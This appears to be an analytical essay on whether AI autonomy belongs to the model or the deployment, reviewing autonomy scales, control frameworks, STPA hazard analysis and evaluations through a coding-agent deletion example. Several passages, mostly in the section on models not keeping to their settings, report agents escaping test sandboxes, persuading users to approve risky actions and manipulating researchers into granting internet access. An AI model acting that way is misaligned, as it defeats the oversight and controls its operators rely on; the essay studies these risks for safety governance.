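The difference between a model and a company's rate of progress began to matter in practice in November. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that the model had not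 met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

An assessor could not easily file the November declaration under any model, because it covers what Anthropic expects to happen when its staff and models work together, and some of the models it depends on don't exist yet.

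### Interventions that only work on the model

Another defence of the model view begins with what people can do about a risk. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that *AI safety is not a model property*. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other interventions belong in the system or the deployment. He thinks that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful, and that finding the best place to intervene takes skill.

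This claim is about remedies and doesn't settle where a risk comes from. It does suggest a workable rule: taxonomies can file a risk under the model when changing the model would reduce it. Under this rule, a risk can appear in two places.

Some remedies are available only to whoever controls the training or the weights. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts ways of limiting what an AI system can do into three layers. Developers can control the training data, they can alter the model's weights or internal representations, and they or others can put guardrails around the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. The software company in the running example can add guardrails, but it can't use the other two layers unless it can retrain the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the guardrails out, whereas knowledge that the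 developer kept out of training stays out until someone adds it through further training.

A developer can try to remove articles on dangerous viruses from the training data without making the model much worse at office work. It's hard to see how to do the same for autonomy, since a useful coding agent needs to plan, persist and use tools. The position paper names two open problems that seem especially serious here. Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and models can combine harmless skills into a harmful one.

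For autonomy, the remaining model-level choices mostly concern the model's propensities and its release. A developer can train a model to stop and ask before it does something irreversible, or can decide not to release it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, similarly writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He says misuse risk depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. This fits O'Keefe's "sometimes" better than a rule that safety always belongs to the model.

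### Governing models before release

In June 2026 the US government took up the idea of checking models before deployment. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

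Access before release suits the model view because few or no customer deployments exist to inspect at that stage. But the June withdrawal also shows a limit to the claim that developers lose control after release. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it had never published their weights. A developer that keeps the weights can also cut off a customer or monitor requests. It still can't tell whether a person at the customer's office reads each command before approving it, so it has some control over access but very little over granted autonomy. The claim that developers lose control is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

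OpenAI's proposal of November 30 attaches limits even more directly to the model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text:

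Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A better model that gave each of them one in five would have a perplexity of 5.

Measuring perplexity requires no harness, tools or permissions, so perplexity comes closer than the time horizon to being a property of the model alone. For the same reason, it seems a poor guide to autonomy. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, but finishing a day-long task also requires recovering from mistakes and knowing when to check something.

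Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Presumably a company close to the limit could use this training to make its model better at long tasks without improving its perplexity. If so, the limit would encourage the kind of training that produces more autonomous agents. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objection doesn't depend on that.

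Perplexity depends least on configuration, but it is a weak indicator of autonomy. The time horizon is a better indicator but depends on the harness. Regulators who want to limit autonomy through the model therefore have to accept one of these drawbacks.

### Is the most autonomous deployment known at release?

A developer who assumes the worst plausible deployment needs an upper bound on what the model could do in it. Capability evaluations give only lower bounds, which is one of the drawbacks Caputo and colleagues list. A model that completes a ten-hour task can do ten-hour tasks, but a failure may be due to the model or to a harness that nobody has improved yet.

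Developers are still learning how much a harness can add, even to their own models. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes several months of work on getting Claude to build complete applications without human intervention. He and his colleagues had earlier raised Claude's performance "well above baseline" with a harness for long coding tasks and instructions for design. If the company that trained the model needed months to find these gains, a short test before release could easily miss them, and thousands of outside programmers will keep looking for them after release.

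METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of outside testing before release. METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23, about seven weeks before Anthropic published the system card. It had interface access to an early snapshot of the model and some information from Anthropic. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These findings are useful for assessing capability, but the evaluation was far from a survey of the deployments that customers might build.

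The developer may not fully know even its own test configuration, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that agents got out of test environments.

Tests can also overestimate a model's autonomy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses projections, so it isn't a direct test of METR's measurements. But METR itself reports that agents do worse on messy tasks than on its tidy, automatically scored ones. For someone preparing for the worst case, overestimating autonomy is less dangerous than underestimating it, because a developer who overestimates it may spend too much on safeguards, while one who underestimates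 it may release a model without the safeguards it needs.

The premise is therefore false if it means that developers know at release what the most autonomous deployment will be. It holds in a weaker form, in which they estimate this, leave a margin and keep testing. METR's error bars would justify planning for at least twice the measured horizon, even without an allowance for better harnesses. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying systems repeatedly, from before pretraining until after deployment, and the EU's code already lets providers treat a change in affordances as a reason to test again. But assessors who reassess a model because it has new tools or a new harness are no longer treating autonomy as fixed by training.

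Assuming the worst also makes the rating less useful to anyone except the developer. The chat assistant and the coding agent would both get the rating for the most autonomous plausible deployment. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release the weights, but it wouldn't help the software company decide whether to switch on automatic approval, because the rating would be the same either way.

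## The case for treating autonomy as a property of the deployment

The software company needs a rating that changes when it switches on automatic approval, and a rating of the deployment would change. On this view, people give a system its autonomy when they decide what it may do, who watches it and who can stop it. The coding agent is more autonomous than the chat assistant because the company set it up that way.

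Arguments for the view come from work on misuse, interaction design and safety engineering, and they differ a good deal in how much they prove.

### Context that the model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety cannot be answered by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing. An email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary unless the attachment is malicious. The model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse all emails.

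Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defenses against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defenses are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

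The essay is mostly about misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents. It also makes exceptions for content that is harmful no matter how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. O'Keefe thinks the exceptions extend to more cases.

The argument also applies to accidents caused by autonomous systems, but in a weaker form. A command that deletes customer records resembles the phishing email, since its effect depends on where it goes. In the chat product, the model can't tell whether a programmer will run the command on a test copy or on live data. But the coding agent has a command line and can often find out, for example by checking which database it is connected to. The company, unlike an attacker, also has no reason to hide this information. The deployment determines what information reaches the model, but how well the model uses it depends largely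 on training.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organization and set out its position. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to do more to reduce risk than align models and limit access to them. They call alignment only one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses" and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central.

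Defenders of the model view also start from the spread of capable models, but they infer that developers should plan for the worst plausible deployment, while Kapoor and colleagues infer that society should strengthen its defenses downstream. Both could be right, since a government can pursue both. The announcement is a research agenda and doesn't test either inference.

### Five roles for the user

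Feng, McDonald and Zhang make the most direct case about autonomy itself. Their paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defines five levels by the role the user plays and illustrates them all with one agent, whose model, tools and environment stay the same. At every level, the user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
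|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over. |
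| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs something like a password, or reaches an action that the user wanted to approve. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log or shut it off. |

Only the user's role changes between the rows, which shows that a developer can vary autonomy while holding capability constant. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

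The chat assistant belongs at level 1, because the programmers plan the work and run all the code. The coding agent belongs at or very near level 5, because it runs commands without anyone's approval. If the company required approval for deletions only, the agent would move down to level 4, even though its weights, tools and credentials stayed the same.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less helpful. Suppose the coding agent stops whenever it lacks a password but still deletes records without asking. Stopping for passwords fits level 4, yet the programmer has no say over deletions, the most dangerous action. An assessor would have to record which actions need approval as well as the overall level.

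Some companies may already be sorting agents this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for assigning risk tiers to agents that organizations build for internal use, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at higher levels. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, praise the levels for making human roles clear but find that the levels include no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what its actions could lead to. An agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised and one that manages a production database unsupervised would both be at level 5.

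The test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose also has a problem. In an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it gets level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluators repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. Autonomy may well be a design decision, but this test seems to measure something close to autonomous capability instead. A company might let a poor agent run unsupervised, yet the test would give that agent a low level because it needs a lot of help to succeed.

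### Reading autonomy from the code

Reading the software can also show what the designer decided. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from its orchestration code, which is roughly the software of the harness. Because the method doesn't run the agent, it costs little and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during a test.

They developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and they score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact and three concern oversight:

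- *Actions*: an agent that can only converse scores lowest, and one that can run any code scores highest.
- *Environment*: the score rises as the agent gains access to the internet and to the machine it runs on. An agent in a Docker container, which walls a program off from the rest of the machine, gets a middle score.
- *Orchestration*: a fixed sequence of steps scores lowest, and an interaction with no set end scores highest.
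- *Human-in-the-loop*: the score depends on how often the agent has to consult a person.
- *Observability*: a dashboard for users scores lowest, and having no logs scores highest.

For most attributes, the scorer looks for a particular setting. In AutoGen, for instance, a developer can set the "human_input_mode" parameter to "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for a person once it has started.

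Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications in this way. Eight applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got it for human-in-the-loop, meaning that their agents never consult the user. The sample is small and includes several platforms on which users build their own agents, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. Application developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container. If defaults are this influential, the framework's developers make part of the deployment decision for thousands of application developers.

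The coding agent in the running example would get the highest score for actions and human-in-the-loop, and probably for environment. The chat assistant would get the lowest for actions. Since none of the settings describes how good the model is, switching to a much weaker model would not change the scores.

Code inspection therefore comes closest to measuring the deployment alone, much as perplexity comes closest to measuring the model alone. Each misses differences in the other factor. Under code inspection, a model that loses track after three commands gets the same score as one that can work for a day in the same deployment.

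Cihon and colleagues recognize that code shows only part of the oversight. In some applications, one agent talks with the user while several others work without human input. The human-in-the-loop score also doesn't capture what people are approving. One agent might need approval after each mouse click, and another only after trying several search tools. Cihon and colleagues think that whether the first is less autonomous might depend on the actions involved. The code also can't show whether reviewers read what they approve.

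### Capability opens up levels of autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives capability a larger role. To define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, it rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. It rates autonomy on a separate scale from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. The levels in between are AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert.

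Morris and colleagues hold that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. They compare this with driving: even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may prefer to drive themselves for pleasure, when teaching a new driver, in a licensing exam, or when the sensors are unreliable. Similarly, an organization could still use a very capable AI system as a consultant. Their example is a code-generating model that speeds up programming, which is close to a chat assistant.

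"Unlocks" refers to the point at which people are likely to succeed in deploying a system at a given level. In 2023 the paper listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked and predicted that full autonomy would probably take a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. But a company can still switch on automatic approval for a mediocre model, and the accidents come from companies that deploy systems at levels where they are unlikely to succeed.

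The scale separates autonomy from capability fairly well, but its top level also depends on the model's propensities. According to Morris and colleagues, the definition of that level implicitly requires that the AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and consult people when needed. A reckless agent with every permission would fail this definition, even though it has as much autonomy as a company can grant.

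### The precedent of driving levels

The engineering society SAE International publishes a standard, J3016, that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites it as proof that a scale of autonomy can anchor regulation and industry practice. Cihon and colleagues explain that the levels depend on which driving tasks the system performs, where it can operate and who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 3 a person has to take over, at level 4 the system handles the problem itself, and at level 5 it can also drive in any environment.

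J3016 assigns levels to driving automation features, not to the car's computer. One car may have a level 3 highway feature and a level 4 parking feature, and the level that applies at a given moment depends on which is switched on. This is a good precedent for the deployment view, because the same hardware and much of the same software can support features at different levels.

A common criticism of J3016 is that a feature's level depends on its manufacturer's stated intent. A feature designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even in a test car with a safety driver watching the road. A manufacturer can also describe a system that does nearly all the driving as level 2 by stating that the driver must supervise at all times. Two cars that behave alike could therefore have different levels, and their manufacturers could have different legal duties.

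Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels are open to the same criticism, since they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to act without its user. The software company could call its programmers "approvers" and leave automatic approval on. As a remedy, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher, and the outside body would run its own tests. A change of tools, environment or model could invalidate the certificate, so even this proposal ties the certified level partly to the model.

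Another drawback of using driving levels as a pattern for AI is that, according to Zheng and colleagues, scales modeled on J3016 often merge technical capability and permitted autonomy into a single progression. Lassiter and Bent describe an adaptation by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in which a level 1 system can do one automated task, a level 2 system can do a range of them, and a level 5 system can do all tasks without oversight or control. A system moves up this scale by becoming more versatile and by losing supervision. The chat assistant has no obvious place on a single scale because its model is versatile but the product has no freedom to act.

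### Hazards belong to the whole system

Safety engineers have a more general reason for looking at the deployment. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Engineers therefore can't determine it by assessing each part separately and adding up the results, as they can with weight.

One example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as designed, so an engineer who tested one in a garage would have found nothing wrong.

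System safety treats a hazard as a state of the whole system, so a component has no hazard level by itself. An anti-theft device can be hazardous on a ferry but harmless in a parking lot. Similarly, how hazardous a model is depends on the product it is used in.

The system-safety argument is sound, but part of it follows from its definition of "hazard". Someone who uses the word for a source of harm, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, can still say that some models are more dangerous than others in almost any setting. The argument rules out giving the model a final risk level, but it allows recording facts about the model that are relevant to that level.

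*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies this tradition to advanced AI. "Downstream" safety is the older kind, in which engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. "Upstream" safety is what AI companies do when they test a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone has settled on a use. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

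McDermid and colleagues also discuss the autonomy domain that Google DeepMind's framework still had in 2024, which concerned models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. They argue that, in terms of downstream effects, this is neither a hazard nor a way for a system to fail. An autonomous model might cause many different harms, use up computing power making pictures of cats, or search for signs of cancer. They suggest calling autonomy a "particular risk", a term safety engineers use for failures with unusually far-reaching consequences. The standard example is an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines all at once.

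Engineers sometimes analyze a component before they know its use, and an automotive standard has a procedure for this. One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis for an electric car motor. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a car might have several motors in different arrangements. Covering all the possibilities was harder than analyzing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so analyzing one by assuming the worst plausible deployment seems like a very large job.

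McDermid and colleagues still see a need for upstream work, because it reveals a model's capabilities and because they think some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, extend well beyond any one application. They describe upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety that also "remains a river in its own right". Under this approach, a maritime agency would check the use of AI for planning ships' voyages, while a national AI regulator would handle risks that cut across industries.

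### One control loop, worked through

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions. Analysts identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the system as a set of controllers and the processes they control. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). Each controller sends commands, receives feedback, and relies on a process model, its working picture of the process it controls.

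Engineers knew that sensors in the Mars Polar Lander's legs would produce a false signal when the legs extended, but nobody wrote this into the software requirements. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. In Thomas's (2024) terms, the controller gave a "disable thruster" command while the spacecraft was in the air because its process model wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground.

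The same analysis applies to the coding agent. The loss is the permanent deletion of the company's current customer records. The hazard is that a command deleting current records can run on the live database when nobody can stop or reverse it. The agent is the controller, the database is the controlled process, and the command to delete selected records is the control action. The feedback is query results and error messages. The process model includes the agent's representation of which records are old.

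*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. Here is how they apply to the delete command:

| Type | Delete command in the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Old records stay in the database. No current records are lost, though the company may break a rule on how long it can keep data. |
| Given when unsafe | The agent runs the command when the selection includes current customers. |
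| Too early or too late | The agent runs the command before the latest backup has finished. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent goes on to further batches after it has deleted all the old records. |

The accident in the running example is in the second row. Analysts next ask how it could happen. The model may misread "old customers" in the programmer's request, which gives the agent a faulty process model. The harness may run the deletion without returning a count of the selected records beforehand, so the agent gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. The credentials allow deletion, although the agent's usual work may not need it. Because automatic approval is on, the programmer learns of the command from the log after it has run.

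Only the misreading comes from the model. The company could address the others without help from the model's developer by requiring a person to compare the number of selected records with the request and confirm that a backup exists before any deletion runs.

In the same loop drawn for the chat assistant, the programmer controls the database, and the model's draft is one of the things the programmer considers. The model may write exactly the same command, but it is no longer the controller. When people call an agent autonomous, they seem to mean in large part that it is a controller with no other controller above it that can step in, and only a deployment can put a model in that position.

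STPA depends on judgment, and Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The method also doesn't identify which cause matters most. A model that never misread a request would have prevented this accident too.

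### When a model does not keep to its settings

All of these arguments depend on the settings actually constraining the model. A capable model may find a way around them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already disclosed escapes from test environments. If an agent can get past its sandbox or obtain credentials that nobody gave it, the autonomy it was granted is a poor guide to what it will do. A misaligned agent might also gain autonomy without bypassing any controls, by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list how to detect and prevent this as an open question.

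System safety researchers reply that a setting the model can get around was never an adequate control, and that this inadequacy is itself a hazard of the system. Carlucci and colleagues analyze a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of their eight hazards is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". From this hazard they derive a requirement that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. On this account, an agent's escape from a sandbox is a failure of the whole deployment, because the sandbox was too weak for the agent it had to contain.

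Their analysis also suggests why safeguards might fall behind. Monitoring with a 30-minute delay may be too slow for an agent that acts quickly. The public documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but don't identify who writes the policies these controls enforce. They also name nobody with authority to shrink a deployment, though they do name someone with authority to expand it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have such people without disclosing it.

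The reply keeps the hazard with the deployment, but the software company can't check whether its safeguards match the model without knowing what the model can do, and it licensed the model from another company. If the software company replaced that model with a more capable one and left every setting alone, a rating based on the settings would stay the same, even if the new model could get out of a sandbox that had held the old one.

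## The case for recording both, and how to do it

The third view is that "autonomy" names two variables, autonomous capability and granted autonomy. A taxonomy therefore needs a field for each and a note on how they interact. The software company can affect the customer records by installing a stronger model or by switching on automatic approval, but a rating of the model reflects only the first change and a rating of the settings only the second.

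With a single field for autonomy, readers can't tell whether the model's capability or its deployment configuration has changed. In *The AI Risk Matrix*, Campbell and Siegel (2025) describe a scheme from the data company Scale AI with a "Model Agency" axis, which they say evaluates "the AI's own capabilities". Yet a model moves along this axis from "Tool" to "Agent" when someone gives it a web browser and a code interpreter. A risk manager who sees an entry move up a tier can't tell whether to contact the model's developer or the person who connected the browser. The EU's code at least lists autonomy under both capability and deployment configuration. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so testing often leaves deployment configuration unmeasured.

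### What an agent can do and what it may do

The distinction predates large language models. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) covers the design of systems whose independence people can raise or lower during use. It divides autonomy into a descriptive dimension, the actions an agent can perform in its circumstances, and a prescriptive one, the actions that people in authority permit or require. An operator can therefore make an agent more independent by improving its skills and resources or by relaxing its rules.

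Designers of software agents in 2004 could list most of what their agents could do, because they had programmed the actions themselves. Nobody can write a complete list for a large language model, so describing what it can do now depends on testing.

Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits. Their causal framework works backwards from an AI system's effects on the world. These effects come from the system's behavior, which depends on its affordances, absolute capabilities and propensities, and these in turn depend on training, deployment design and governance.

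They treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent and want audits to become more demanding as either grows. One of their main recommendations is auditing any proposal to expand a system's affordances, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### Two sets of actions

The third view becomes more precise if each field records a set of actions. Let C be the actions that the model can complete reliably when properly equipped, and let P be the actions that the deployment equips the system to take and permits without approval. If the settings hold, the actions that the system completes successfully without approval lie in C ∩ P, the overlap of the two sets. (This leaves out lucky successes at things the model can't do reliably.)

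Three other situations need names:

- *Unused capability* is in C but outside P. The model could do it, but the deployment doesn't let it do so alone.
- *Permission beyond competence* is in P but outside C. The deployment lets the system try something that the model can't do reliably.
- *Breach* is an event in which the system acts outside P without approval because a control failed. A model that breaches its settings successfully is usually drawing on unused capability.

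For the chat assistant, P contains only writing replies, so almost everything in C goes unused. When the company built the coding agent, C stayed the same and P grew to include every command the credentials allow. The two sets limit what the agent can do on its own, but how much of that it will do also depends on its propensities and its users. This fits Anthropic's finding that models, users and products jointly produce autonomy in use.

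The deletion accident's place depends on how the assessor words the action. "Run a delete command" is in both sets, because the model writes valid commands and the harness runs them. "Delete the records the programmer meant, and no others" is in P, but the accident suggests it is outside C. The second wording is more useful because it describes what the company wanted. But permissions usually list commands and capability tests usually report tasks, so someone has to put both in the same terms before comparing them.

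C also needs a success rate. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish generic capabilities, such as being able to hit a home run, from specific ones, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. C contains generic capabilities, so a model can still fail on a given attempt at a task in C. The required success rate should depend on how much damage a failure would do. The 50% success rate behind METR's best-known time horizon would be far too low for deleting customer records.

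Permitting a model to act beyond its competence is especially dangerous when it can't reliably detect where that competence ends. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents that could send email, run shell commands and manage files. The agents appeared unable to recognize reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. An agent like this won't hand over a task at the edge of C, so the deployment has to stop it there.

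P is easier to write down than C, but a list of tools is not enough. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a stockbroker but has no authority to place orders. It adds that prompts and instructions may steer an agent but don't by themselves create enforceable limits. Suppose the software company writes "never delete records without asking" in the coding agent's instructions and changes nothing else. Deletion is now nominally outside P, but the limit holds only if the model obeys the instruction. The permission field should therefore record what enforces each limit.

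Permissions can also combine across agents. A coding agent without deletion rights might ask a maintenance agent that has them to delete something. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes counting the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence, because reviewing permissions one at a time may miss such combinations. This method is deliberately cautious, and some of the paths of influence it flags would never lead to an action.

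### Two placement tests

To decide which field a risk belongs in, an assessor can run two tests, at least as thought experiments. If the risk changes when the configuration changes and the model stays fixed, it belongs in the deployment field. If the risk changes when the model changes and the configuration stays fixed, it belongs in the model field.

Some problems are easy to attribute to either the model or its deployment configuration. If the harness saves customers' passwords in an unprotected log, replacing the model doesn't help. Nor does changing the approval rules for database commands fix a model that keeps recommending an outdated encryption method.

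The deletion accident passes both tests. Suppose that in 2% of clean-up requests the current model writes a command that would delete current records, that a better model does so in 0.2%, and that a human reviewer would catch 95% of these commands. With these invented figures, the expected number of wrongful deletions per 1,000 requests would be:

| | Automatic approval | A person reviews deletions |
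|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20 | 1 |
| Better model | 2 | 0.1 |

Adding a reviewer prevents 19 of the 20 deletions, and replacing the model prevents 18. These can't be the deployment's and the model's shares of the risk, because they add up to 37. If the company already had the better model, adding the reviewer would prevent only 1.9 deletions. The deployment's share of the risk therefore depends on which model is used. The interaction note should record that the two factors multiply.

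A single change can also lower one risk while raising another. A more capable model may read requests more accurately, which reduces the range of actions it is permitted to take but can't perform competently. But it may also be better at escaping a sandbox, which makes a breach more likely. Assessors therefore have to test each risk separately, because asking whether the new model makes "the agent" riskier won't produce a useful answer.

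The second test, which holds the configuration fixed while changing the model, may be impossible to run cleanly with very capable models, because the new model might change the configuration itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that capabilities and affordances may stop being independent in such models. They describe a system that can reach the world only through a terminal used by researchers, and that manipulates the researchers into giving it internet access.

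Researchers already run versions of both tests. *Workerville* (2026) compares each of six models on the same task under two configurations. Broadly the same configurations were worse across models. This pattern was less consistent for production deviation, a type of misconduct, where the correlations between models ranged from 0.295 to 0.898. A configuration that is relatively safe with one model is therefore probably relatively safe with another, but not for every kind of misconduct.

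*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in coding agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold (the harness) and the pairing of the two. The cleanest comparison covered ten models and ten scaffolds, leaving out any that appeared in only one pairing. The model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. The sample was small, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. When two models ran in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. For coding ability, a rating from one good scaffold is therefore a reasonable guide to how models would rank in another.

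Safety scores seem to be less predictable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that scaffolds have a small effect on average, but the effect was as large as 47.5 percentage points for a DeepSeek model on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA. An assessor who relied on the average would have left the interaction note blank for that model. These results support having an interaction note, but they don't show what to write in it about autonomy, because none of them directly measures how independently agents act.

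### Schemes that record more than one field

Several existing schemes have more than one field, but extra fields help only if they separate the model from the deployment.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each agent an "agentic profile" with four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much the agent can affect its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is how well the agent can break down and balance difficult goals, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get level 3 for autonomy. Claude also gets level 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo gets level 1 because it can affect only a simulated game.

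Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools, and they see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment. But a profile describes the whole agent, so a reader can't tell how much of it would stay the same if the settings changed. The coding agent is also hard to place on the efficacy scale because it changes a live database directly. That fits neither a "mediated" environment, where an agent affects the real world only through people, nor a "physical" one, where it handles tangible objects.

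The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has many more fields, nearly all about the deployment. An assessor picks one of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five autonomy levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, system reach, data sensitivity and autonomy again. None of the twelve measures how well the model does its job. For coding assistants, ARC adds a checklist of 20 capabilities and a choice of four deployment types, from autocomplete to "Production-Connected", but neither affects the final tier. The coding agent would be in the top tier whichever model it used.

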